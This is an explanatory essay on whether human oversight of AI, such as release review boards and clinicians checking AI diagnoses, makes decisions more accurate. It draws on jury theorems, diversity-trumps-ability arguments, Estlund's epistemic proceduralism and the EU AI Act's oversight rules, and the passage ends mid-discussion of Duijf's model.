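# Does human oversight of AI make decisions more accurate, or only pass on the quality of its inputs?

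## What does it mean to say that oversight improves a decision?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor an AI system, judge its output and step in when something is wrong. The overseer may be one person, such as a doctor who checks a suggested diagnosis, or a board that decides whether a company may release a new model. One common reason legislators and companies give for oversight is that it leads to better decisions. Philosophers have long discussed a similar claim about voting and public debate, known as epistemic democracy, which holds that democratic procedures are valuable at least partly because they tend to reach correct decisions.

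In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to release a new AI model and needs a board's approval. The developer supplies a safety report with the results of its tests. Nine reviewers read the report, discuss it for a day and vote. Six vote for release and three against, so the developer releases the model.

The board's inputs are what it starts with, namely the safety report and the knowledge and skill of its nine members. Its procedure is the rules for who reviews, what they may ask for, how they discuss the case and how their votes combine into a verdict. Suppose the board approves the model, and it turns out to help criminals carry out cyberattacks. If the developer never ran the test that would have revealed this, the inputs were at fault, and nine other reviewers under the same rules would probably have made the same mistake. The procedure was at fault if two reviewers noticed the missing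 test but the rules gave them no chance to mention it before the vote. The distinction is not always this clear, because a rule that lets reviewers demand more tests is part of the procedure and also changes the evidence.

The epistemic value of a procedure is what it contributes to reaching correct or well-founded judgements. Suppose the board judges 100 models on reports of similar quality. A reviewer picked at random would get 70 right, and the majority vote gets 78 right, so voting adds eight correct verdicts over relying on a single reviewer. If fuller safety reports raised these figures to 85 and 93, the increase of 15 in each would come from the reports, and voting would still add eight. Jury theorems, which are mathematical results about the reliability of group votes, give conditions under which voting should produce a gain like this.

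Counting correct verdicts requires a procedure-independent standard, which is a measure of whether a decision is correct that does not refer to how the board made it. For the release board, it might be whether the model would cause more than a stated amount of harm in its first year of use. Without such a standard, "the board got it right" can only mean that the board followed its own rules. The standard is hard to apply to models the board blocks, because they are never released and nobody sees whether blocking them was a mistake. The standard must also specify how bad it is to block a harmless model compared with releasing a dangerous one, since a board that blocked every model would release no dangerous ones and still be wrong about every safe one.

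### Accuracy, legitimacy and trust

Review can make decisions more accurate, more legitimate or more trusted, and any of these can happen without the others. Defenders of oversight often fail to separate them. If the nine reviewers answer to an elected parliament and publish their reasons, even a wrong verdict may have a legitimacy that the developer's own decision would lack. A secret panel of excellent engineers might be right more often but have no legitimacy.

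Many of the reasons for oversight have little to do with accuracy. AlgoSoc's *Designing a ‘fair’ human-in-the-loop* (2025), a blog post from a research programme on algorithms and society, summarises eight roles that the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price identified for people who work alongside automated systems. One is to improve accuracy. The others are to limit the damage from bad outcomes, give reasons, treat people with dignity, carry the liability, slow the system down, preserve a job, or signal that some regulatory work has taken place.

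*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) groups the arguments that tie oversight to fairness into three kinds: people can correct bias and error, answer for mistakes where a machine cannot, and bring empathy to a case. Its example of empathy is a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that the student is caring for siblings at home, and extends a deadline. This looks partly like an argument about accuracy, because the teacher learned a relevant fact that a grading system did not have. The better decision comes at least partly from a better input.

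Human oversight can increase trust in decisions without making them more accurate. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes two imaginary hospitals that use a tool called DocBot to write treatment plans. AutoMedica uses the plans unchanged, while doctors at BetterTogether review them and may change them. According to the article, a growing number of studies find that people feel more comfortable with AI in high-risk settings when a human takes part, but there is limited evidence that the human reduces the risks. If BetterTogether's doctors approve every plan DocBot proposes, the two hospitals make the same mistakes, even though BetterTogether's patients are more confident in their treatment.

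Legitimacy may well justify oversight even when the overseers correct no errors. But oversight has epistemic value only if it makes decisions more accurate, and a survey showing that patients like having a doctor involved is not evidence that it does.

### Before or after the decision

Overseers also differ in when they can act. The legal scholar Johann Laux calls human involvement "first-degree oversight" if it can change an AI system's initial decision before it takes effect. Corrêa and colleagues describe an example from border control, in which police officers review the probabilities an AI system produces from air passengers' records before deciding whether to investigate a traveller further. Laux calls a later review or audit "second-degree oversight" if it can correct a decision but had no part in shaping it. For example, in 2022 Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts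 on Facebook and Instagram, restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Facebook's partly automated system had removed.

What counts as an improvement depends on whether the review happens before or after the decision takes effect. An officer who recognises a false alarm spares the traveller an investigation. An appeals body that restores a removed post cannot undo the time it was missing, and it rules only on the cases it takes up, so all of its rulings could be correct while thousands of wrong removals stand. But it may have better evidence, because some consequences of the original decision are visible by then.

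A review board, a standing group that judges AI systems or projects rather than single outputs, can be either a first-degree or a second-degree overseer. The nine reviewers vote before release. If they can block the model or insist on changes, they are first-degree overseers because they affect every decision it later makes, though indirectly. A board that reads a system's logs after an incident is second-degree.

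Some oversight boards have too little power either to make decisions more accurate or to pass on the quality of their inputs. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the group had no power to alter the algorithm's use. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the case. Even if the advisers were a good input, their judgement could affect the grades only if Ofqual chose to listen.

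### What EU law requires of overseers

Legislators do claim that oversight makes decisions more accurate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including systems for recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Act does not explicitly list human autonomy as an aim, although legal scholars and earlier EU policy documents often did.

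Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be in a position to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
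- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this is about finding and correcting errors. Understanding the system and interpreting its output depend on the overseer's knowledge, so they concern the inputs. The powers to override and stop the system are part of the procedure.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from camera footage, the rules also forbid anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The recital explaining the rule (as reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya) refers to the significant consequences of an incorrect match.

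The double check is a clear example of a procedure meant to prevent mistakes. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and that their errors are independent. Both will confirm a false match only 1% of the time, but at least one will reject a true match 19% of the time. Legislators evidently thought it much worse to accuse the wrong person than to miss the right one. Whether the double check improves decisions depends on how much worse it is, and on how many of the system's matches are false.

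Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do but sets no required success rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A company could pass a checklist with overseers who miss most errors. The In-Mind article calls the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve".

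The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to apply them from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. The law's recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national governance. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

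The EDPS's 2025 paper defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Under this definition, meaningful oversight always improves decisions, so the open question is whether a given arrangement is meaningful. The EDPS warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, which suggests that oversight cannot make up for a bad system.

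### Better than what?

Whether oversight improves a decision can depend on the baseline. The In-Mind article gives a hypothetical example in which DocBot diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and human doctors manage 80%. Doctors who review DocBot's work will catch some of its errors but also overturn some correct diagnoses. If, out of 100 patients, they correct 5 of DocBot's 10 errors but turn 9 of its 90 correct diagnoses into mistakes, the reviewed diagnoses are correct for 90 + 5 − 9 = 86 patients. That is better than the doctors would do alone, but worse than DocBot would.

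| Baseline | Correct diagnoses out of 100 | Effect of the review (86 correct) |
|---|---|---|
| The doctors alone | 80 | 6 more |
| DocBot alone | 90 | 4 fewer |
| The better of the two | 90 | 4 fewer |
| The same doctors and DocBot under different rules | 91 | 5 fewer |

The figure of 91 assumes that doctors must write down their own diagnosis before they see DocBot's, and may overturn DocBot's only with a written reason. If they still catch 5 errors but now overturn only 4 correct diagnoses, the total is 91. Experiments would have to show whether such a rule has that effect.

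Human review makes decisions more accurate than the AI alone only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce. Let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *s* the share of its right outputs that they make wrong. Accuracy after review is *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. This is higher than *p* only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *ps*, or equivalently if *c*/*s* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). This threshold rises with the AI's accuracy. If DocBot is right in 90% of cases, doctors must be more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. At 99%, they must be more than 99 times as likely.

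Real experiments show the same reversal. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. They measured each result in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention, but worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. An earlier analysis by the same team, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a gain of 0.64 on the first comparison and a loss of 0.23 on the second.

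Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a test of the AI on its own. The rest could show a gain over unaided people but not a loss against the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the 171 may not be typical of the rest, and the pool mixes decisions with creative work, and accuracy with speed. The pool is therefore fairly weak evidence about oversight in particular, but much stronger evidence that a study's choice of baseline can determine whether it reports a benefit.

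The right baseline depends on who is asking. A hospital that has no AI and is considering DocBot needs the comparison with doctors alone, while one that already uses DocBot and wonders whether review is worth the doctors' time needs the comparison with DocBot alone. Comparing with whichever of the two performs better is the strictest test, but it requires measuring both. The EDPS checklist includes periodically testing operators without the system's support, which would show how well they perform alone, and measuring how oversight affects the quality of decisions. It also includes tracking how often operators override the system, but that number is of little use without knowing whether the overrides were correct. DocBot's reviewers overrode it in at least 14 cases, and DocBot had been right in 9 of them.

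Comparing reviewed decisions with those made by the doctor alone or DocBot alone cannot isolate the effect of the procedure, because removing DocBot also removes evidence and removing the doctor also removes medical knowledge. To measure that effect, an experimenter has to keep the evidence and the people's abilities the same and change only the rules. For the release board, the experimenter could give the same safety report to two equally able groups of nine, and have one group vote before discussing it and the other vote afterwards.

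## Why might a group judge better than its members?

There are theoretical reasons to expect the rules of a review to matter even when the people and the evidence stay the same. Most come from epistemic democrats, who were thinking of juries, parliaments and electorates, but a defender of review boards can use the same arguments.

Estlund and Landemore's *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* (2018) traces this school to a 1986 article by the philosopher Joshua Cohen. Cohen requires a standard that is independent of the procedure, votes that express judgements about what meets that standard, and an account of how voters adjust their beliefs in light of other people's. Votes can easily fail to express such judgements. A reviewer who votes to release a model because her department needs the revenue is expressing a preference, so her vote is no evidence of whether the model is safe.

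### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet studied groups that choose between two options by majority vote, such as a jury deciding whether a defendant is guilty. One option is correct, whatever the group decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem two premises:

- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than 1/2.
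- **Independence:** whether one voter is right has no bearing on how likely another is to be right.

If both hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1 (considering only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties).

If three voters are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases. Exactly two are right in another 44.1%, because any one of the three could be wrong, and each of those outcomes has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 14.7%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and in more than half of those cases two voters outvote a third who is wrong.

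For a group of *n*, the probability that exactly *k* members are right is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*, multiplied by *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Adding this up for every *k* above *n*/2 gives the probability that the majority is right.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 32% | 27% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
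| 60% | 68% | 73% | 85% |
| 70% | 84% | 90% | 98% |

The votes behave like tosses of a biased coin. Over enough tosses, the share of heads settles close to the coin's bias, so a coin that favours heads even slightly will almost certainly produce more heads than tails. But when the bias is slight, this can take many tosses. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, says that if 1,000 people are each right 51% of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right. The formula gives only about 73%, and it takes about 10,000 such people to reach 98%.

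To see what the voting rule contributes, keep the same nine reviewers and change how their votes count. Suppose half of the models they judge are safe, and each reviewer has a 70% chance of judging a model correctly whether it is safe or dangerous. If one reviewer picked by lot decides, the verdict is right 70% of the time. If the majority decides, it is right 90% of the time. If release needs all nine votes, the board blocks practically every dangerous model but approves only 4% of the safe ones, so it is right about 52% of the time. (It might still be the best rule, if releasing a dangerous model is far worse than blocking a safe one.)

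Majority voting adds 20 points of accuracy only because each reviewer is already better than chance. If each were right 40% of the time, the same rule would lower accuracy by 13 points, because it magnifies a tendency to be wrong as well as a tendency to be right.

The members also have to make different mistakes. In the hypothetical board, the reviewers got 70 models out of 100 right and their majority got 78. A majority of nine independent reviewers would have got 90, so the board's reviewers must often have been wrong about the same models. People with different training and sources are less likely to make the same mistakes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats diversity as a form of independence. A secret ballot prevents reviewers from copying one another, but they can still share an error if they have all read the same misleading report.

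Discussion gives each member more to go on but also makes their judgements more alike. If a day of discussion raised every reviewer's accuracy from 70% to 80% but made all nine always agree, the board would be right 80% of the time, compared with 90% if it had voted before the discussion.

Adding people does not always help either. If an expert who is right 90% of the time decides by majority vote with two independent colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the group is right only 79% of the time. This problem does not arise under the theorem's assumption that everyone is equally competent.

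### Diversity and ability

Condorcet's voters choose between two options they are given. People who talk to each other can also find new evidence and think of new options. Estlund and Landemore illustrate this with the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a jury begins by voting eleven to one to convict a young man of murder. The dissenter then produces a cheap switchblade he bought near the court, which matches the supposedly unusual murder weapon. Another juror, who grew up in a slum, explains how people hold such a knife, which casts doubt on what a witness described. All twelve eventually vote to acquit.

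A majority vote at the start would have convicted the defendant. The jurors' knowledge of knives was an input, but the unanimity rule gave one dissenter time to draw it out. Discussion can remove a bad argument, whereas in Condorcet's theorem the errors remain and other votes outweigh them.

*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) presents a mathematical model of people who improve on one another's ideas. In the model, every possible solution has a value. Each solver has a way of representing the problem and a method of searching for better solutions, and stops when that method finds none. The next solver starts from the solution where the last one stopped. The group stops when no member can improve on the current solution.

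Suppose a board is choosing among four plans for releasing a model, W, X, Y and Z, worth 2, 6, 8 and 10 points. The table shows which plans three reviewers would settle on if they worked alone.

| Starting plan | Ada stops at | Ben stops at | Cy stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (2) | Z (10) | X (6) | W (2) |
| X (6) | Z (10) | X (6) | Z (10) |
| Y (8) | Y (8) | Z (10) | Y (8) |
| Z (10) | Z (10) | Z (10) | Z (10) |
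| Average | 9.5 | 8 | 7.5 |

Two people who think exactly like Ada will get stuck whenever they start at Y, so as a pair they average 9.5. Ben and Cy are each worse than Ada, but together they always reach Z. If they start at W, Ben moves to X and Cy moves from there to Z. If they start at Y, Ben goes straight to Z.

Hong and Page proved that something similar happens in general under four conditions:

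- The solvers are intelligent, meaning that they never make a solution worse.
- The problem is difficult, so no solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- The solvers are diverse, so for every solution short of the best, at least one of them can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Under Hong and Page's assumptions, with probability one, there is some group size and some larger pool of candidates for which a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the pool's best performers. A large enough random group will almost certainly include someone who can find an improvement wherever the others get stuck, so it finds the best solution. The best performers become more alike as the pool grows. In the version Hong and Page prove, the same type of solver can appear many times, so the top performers in a very large pool are all copies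 of the single best solver and get stuck in the same places.

The theorem shows only that such sizes exist, so it guarantees nothing about a board of nine. It also requires more than two possible solutions, so it fits the search for a good release plan better than a vote to release or block. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson rejects the argument as fundamentally flawed.

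Hong and Page also ran simulations in which solvers searched for high values among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver's method was an ordered list of three different jumps, each between 1 and 12 places, which allows 1,320 possible solvers. With the list (1, 4, 11), for example, a solver looks one place ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of the three jumps leads to one. Over 50 trials, the ten best solvers reached an average of 92.56 as a group, and ten random ones reached 94.53. With twenty in each group, the gap shrank from about two points to about one, because the twenty best were more varied than the ten best.

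In one run, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 alone and scored 93.2 together, a gain of 6.1 points. The ten random solvers averaged 85.6 alone and scored 94.7 together, a gain of 9.1. Passing solutions along helped both groups a great deal, and diversity increased the benefit. But the random group had only a small gap in ability to overcome. The best solver in that run scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, a much narrower range than one would expect among applicants to a review board.

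The model also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution when they see it. In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, Landemore (2012) compares this to having an "oracle" that tells the group what each proposal is worth. Cy could build on Ben's suggestion only because both could see that X was better than W. If the reviewers cannot tell which of two release plans is safer, passing a plan from one reviewer to the next may make it worse.

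### From problem solvers to citizens

Landemore, a political scientist, extends the theorem to democracy by treating political debate as a shared search for solutions. One of her examples is Wooster Square, a neighbourhood of New Haven, Connecticut, where people were getting mugged on a dark bridge. Residents met the police and city officials, and the police began to park a car at the corner in the evenings, but the muggings resumed whenever the car was away. Somebody suggested lights. A city technician warned that a high-voltage system under the bridge would complicate electric lighting, so somebody else suggested solar lamps. When the city's accountant said there was no money for them, another participant proposed asking for federal stimulus funds. The city installed three solar lamps for $40,000, and Landemore knew of no further muggings there as of November 2010.

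The technician's knowledge of the cables and the accountant's knowledge of the budget were inputs. The meetings contributed by letting anyone speak and letting each person work on the previous suggestion. The story illustrates the argument but can't prove it, because Landemore reconstructed the discussion herself, the muggings might have stopped for another reason, and nobody knows what the police would have tried next on their own.

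She claims more generally that "numbers trump ability". Larger groups usually contain more ways of thinking, so other things being equal, including more people should make a group better at solving problems even if it somewhat lowers the members' average ability. The members must be reasonably competent, and they must want the same outcome, as the residents of Wooster Square did. A release board on which some members want safety and others want revenue would not meet the second condition.

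A whole country is too large to deliberate together, so a smaller group has to be selected. Landemore argues for drawing representatives by lot. Elections favour richer and more educated people, and those who run for office may have similar personalities. A random sample has only average ability, but it preserves the variety of the population.

Landemore accepts that picking people for their differences would work better than picking them at random if we knew which problems were coming. A parliament does not know, and if it were filled with economists of rival schools, its members might disagree about inflation but think alike on everything else. The case for random selection is weaker for a board that only reviews AI models, because its organisers know much more about what it will face. Landemore's argument would then favour choosing, say, a security engineer, a doctor and a fraud investigator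 over drawing nine names at random.

Landemore describes her case as purely a priori and as applying to an ideal type of democratic debate. Landemore and Sakai (2024), in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, later reviewed results on the diversity theorem systematically and concluded that they generally support including more people, but also support giving experts a larger role in certain contexts. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, considers it unwarranted to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies, as many critics have.

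### Learning from mistakes

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that both theorems miss important features of real democracies, including how democracies discover their mistakes. She builds on John Dewey, who thought that people gain knowledge by identifying problems and overcoming them. On this view, a new law is a kind of experiment. People with different lives know different things about a problem, so they pool their knowledge in discussion and vote for a policy to try. Those who live under the policy then discover where it fails and make this known through protests and at the next election.

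Anderson's main case is community forestry groups in South Asia, which she thinks learned less than they could have because they suppressed women's participation. If women gather a village's firewood, they will know where the trees are thinning and which restrictions their neighbours cannot live with. A committee that does not hear from them lacks this information, however sensibly it votes.

Voting rules cannot create this kind of local knowledge, but they affect whether it reaches the group and whether anyone can reopen a decision that has gone wrong. Suppose a board approves 100 models, 10 of them by mistake, and withdraws 6 of those 10 after users complain. Four mistakes remain, even though the reviewers judged no better at the first vote. If the minority wrote down its objections at the time, the board can start with those objections when it investigates complaints.

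Complaints still come too late for some users, and nobody can complain about a blocked model. Unlike Condorcet's argument about voting, Anderson's argument about learning gives no figure for how much a group gains. But it explains how a group can improve even if nobody was right at the start, and it is the best of these arguments for second-degree oversight.

### Authority without correctness

Estlund requires much less accuracy than the other epistemic democrats, because his main question is why people should comply with a decision they believe is wrong. If they had to comply only when the decision was in fact correct, then after a close vote nearly half the voters might think it incorrect and see no reason to obey.

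Another answer is that the procedure was fair. In an earlier essay, *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund objects that nothing is fairer than tossing a coin. Citizens could debate a tax law for months and then pick at random from the proposals that had any support. Everyone would have an equal chance, but hardly anyone would accept laws made this way. Estlund concludes that we value votes partly because we expect them to do better than chance.

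Estlund argues that even if accuracy matters, experts do not have a right to rule just because they know better: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks political authority needs a justification that is acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. These include the views of reasonable people who disagree about who the experts are, but not those of someone who believes that their own race should rule others.

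Estlund calls the resulting position epistemic proceduralism. It holds that a democratic decision has authority because it comes from a procedure that does better than random and is the most accurate of the procedures acceptable to all qualified points of view. Suppose a panel of engineers would be right 85% of the time, a mixed board 75%, and a coin flip 50%. If reasonable people dispute how to choose the engineers but can all accept the mixed board, the mixed board should decide. Its decisions have authority even in the 25% of cases where it is wrong, although Estlund allows that some decisions are too unjust to bind anyone.

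His model is the jury trial. A jailer who believes a prisoner is innocent may not free him, and a neighbour who believes an acquitted man is guilty may not punish him. Both must respect the verdict even if it is mistaken, partly because trials tend to reach the right result. If courts decided at random, it would be hard to see why anyone should respect them.

Estlund hopes to show that democracy beats chance by appealing to discussion rather than Condorcet's jury theorem, because political choices often involve more than two options and voters who share a prejudice can easily do worse than a coin flip. A trial provides testimony, cross-examination and joint deliberation, but these are worth little unless the jurors make an effort. Estlund accepts that a democracy of mostly selfish and uninformed voters would lack the accuracy on which its authority depends.

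By Estlund's argument, a developer may have a duty not to release a model that a review board blocks. But he does not think a modestly accurate procedure gives people much reason to change their minds, so the developer may still believe the board is wrong. The duty also depends on who set up the board. Estlund observes that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, and a company that sets up its own board and promises to follow its verdicts has consented too. A regulator that imposes a board on companies cannot rely on that consent, so it needs a justification like Estlund's.

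"Better than random" is a low bar. If 90% of models are safe, a board that approved all of them without reading anything would be right 90% of the time, while a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. The bar also has no meaning without a standard of correctness that is independent of the procedure, and Fabienne Peter's *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* criticises Estlund for giving correctness so much weight.

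## Do these arguments hold outside ideal conditions?

No real board fully meets the conditions of Condorcet's theorem or of Hong and Page's. Board members read the same report, differ in ability and sometimes want different things. This does not refute the theorems, because a model can omit many details and still be roughly right. One way to test an unrealistic premise is to replace it with a more realistic one and see how the conclusion changes. If groups still judge better than their members, even by a smaller margin, the premise was a harmless simplification. If the advantage disappears or reverses, the conclusion depends on the premise, and anyone who uses the theorem to defend a review board must show that the board satisfies it.

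### Independence and competence

In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) argues that no single understanding of probability justifies both of the theorem's premises, independence and competence, although both sound reasonable.

Suppose that probability describes one particular case, with one model, one safety report and one day of discussion. Dietrich calls anything that can affect more than one vote a common cause. The report, the discussion and the temperature of the room are all common causes. Once all the common causes are fixed, the votes vary only for private reasons, such as how well each reviewer slept, so it is plausible that the votes are independent.

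We can't justify assuming that each reviewer is competent, meaning more likely to be right than wrong. In some cases the evidence is misleading and points to the wrong answer even when people interpret it as well as possible. Dietrich's example is an innocent defendant who falsely confesses to protect the real murderer. Similarly, if a report strongly suggests that a model is safe, an observer who sees it can infer that each reviewer will probably vote for release. Each reviewer is then very likely to be right if the model is safe and very likely to be wrong if it isn't. The observer would have to know whether the model is safe to tell whether the reviewers are competent, and that knowledge would make the vote unnecessary.

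Now suppose the probability is for a case drawn at random from all those the board might face. Competence is easy to defend, since misleading cases are presumably a minority. Dietrich adds that people who noticed they were usually wrong could become competent by reversing all their judgements. But independence fails. If a model is dangerous and 99 of 100 reviewers have voted to release it, the report was probably misleading, so the last reviewer will probably vote for release too. If the votes were independent, we could learn nothing about the last vote from the first 99.

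Voters can make the same mistakes even if they never talk to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. The advisers all see the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same faulty theories, so most of them will give the same wrong answer.

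### A theorem with weaker premises

Dietrich and Spiekermann solve this by holding the common causes fixed, which makes independence plausible, and by requiring less competence of voters. They call a case easy if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and difficult if each is more likely to be wrong.

A majority vote can be less accurate than a single voter, even when voters are right more than half the time on average. In one example, half of the cases are easy, and each voter gets these right 99% of the time. The other half are difficult, and each voter gets these right 49% of the time. A single voter is right in 74% of cases overall. The majority vote of a very large group is right about practically every easy case but wrong about practically every difficult one, so it is right in only about 50% of cases.

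Their replacement premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "tendency to competence", excludes this example. It requires that cases in which voters have a 70% chance of being right be at least as common as cases in which they have a 30% chance. The same must hold for 60% and 40%, 51% and 49%, and every other pair that adds up to 100%. All voters must still be equally competent on any given case.

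From these premises, Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones, again considering only odd sizes. But as groups grow, their accuracy now approaches the share of easy cases plus half the share in which voters are exactly as good as a coin flip, rather than 100%.

If a board grows from 7 members to 25, its accuracy on the 70% cases rises from about 87% to 98%, and its accuracy on the 30% cases falls by the same amount, from about 13% to 2%. Because the 70% cases are at least as common, the gains at least make up for the losses.

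The table compares two kinds of group. In both, each member is right 62% of the time overall. In the first, the members are fully independent, as Condorcet assumed. In the second, 80% of cases are easy and each member gets them right 70% of the time, while 20% are difficult and each member gets them right 30% of the time.

| Size of group | Majority right, fully independent members | Majority right, with easy and difficult cases |
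|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 67% |
| 7 | 75% | 72% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% |
| Extremely large | nearly 100% | 80% |

In this example, Condorcet's unrealistic premise makes the estimated accuracy only three points too high for a board of seven, but twenty points too high for an electorate. Without that premise, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but even huge groups can be wrong.

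However, the new premise is not always true. If a company's staff send the board only the cases that confused them, the board may see more difficult cases than easy ones. A majority vote could then make the board less accurate than a single member.

### Objections to the diversity theorem

Hong and Page's theorem has attracted more hostile criticism. Thompson attacked its mathematics, as did Romaniega (2023) in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, who also criticized Landemore's use of the theorem. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, finds Thompson's criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but credits her with showing how much the result depends on randomness. Even if the proof is sound, the theorem's assumptions may not fit a real board.

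The most serious mismatch is that the theorem requires more than two options. Weymark shows why in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy*. Suppose a board must either release a model or block it, and blocking is better. The theorem assumes that the problem is difficult, meaning that no reviewer finds the best option from every starting point. Reviewers never make a solution worse, so anyone who starts at "block" stays there. Every reviewer who starts at "release" must therefore get stuck there. But the theorem also assumes that for every option short of the best, some reviewer can improve on it. A reviewer who can move from "release" to "block" finds the best option from both starting points, which contradicts the first assumption.

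Weymark points out that deliberative assemblies often consider only two options. Adding a third removes the contradiction in the theorem's assumptions. If the board may also release the model to 1,000 testers, and this is the best choice, one reviewer might see that it is better than a full release and another that it is better than blocking the model. A rule that lets reviewers propose alternatives could therefore matter a great deal, because without it the theorem offers the board no support.

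Hong and Page's computer simulations are weak evidence about real experts. They assigned random values to the points on a circle, so a solver's success on one circle was no reason to expect success on the next. Duijf (2026), in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, accepts the finding of two earlier studies that the model's "experts" do not succeed repeatedly, although real experts would be expected to. The solvers also never change their methods, whereas a real panel that gets stuck can order another test or call someone who knows more.

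Another problem is the "oracle", the assumption that everyone recognises a better solution on seeing it. Benson, in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, argues that this assumption makes political problems look much simpler than they are, and instead makes a more modest case for diversity based on diminishing returns. A board with six security engineers probably gains less from a seventh than from its first doctor, even if nobody can say for certain which proposal is best. Benson thinks that choosing people by lot would achieve the benefits of diversity better than elections or rule by experts.

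Differences in values can also end the search early. In the example of the four release plans, Ben could improve plan W to X, and Cy could then improve X to Z. But if Ben cares more about revenue than safety, he may reject Z, leaving the group at X. Ada could get from W to Z on her own. When people disagree about what counts as an improvement, they cannot build on each other's work as easily. The outcome then depends more on what each can do alone, which favours groups of able people.

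Landemore concludes from Hong and Page's results that democracy is likely to decide better than any non-democratic alternative. Ancell (2016), in *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)*, thinks the results suggest that some non-democratic bodies would probably do better. In the example of the four plans, Ben and Cy always reach the best plan together, but so do Ada and Ben, and a minister could appoint Ada and Ben without consulting anyone. This is a serious objection to an argument for democracy but a minor one to an argument for review boards, because their members are usually appointed.

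Landemore says that her case is a priori and concerns an ideal type. This answers some of these critics, because she need not claim that actual parliaments debate well. But it also means her argument cannot show that a particular board is accurate. Someone would first have to check that the board's members share a goal, can recognise good proposals and get stuck in different places.

### Diverse teams and expert teams on yes-or-no questions

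Hong and Page's model does not cover yes-or-no questions, so Duijf built one that does. It has 13 or 17 independent sources of information, some more reliable than others. Each person consults five sources and believes whatever most of them indicate. Duijf compared the nine people who were most accurate individually with nine people whose sources overlapped as little as possible.

The nine experts were too similar to help each other much. They all relied on the two best sources, and between them they consulted only nine sources. Their vote was at most 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the best expert alone.

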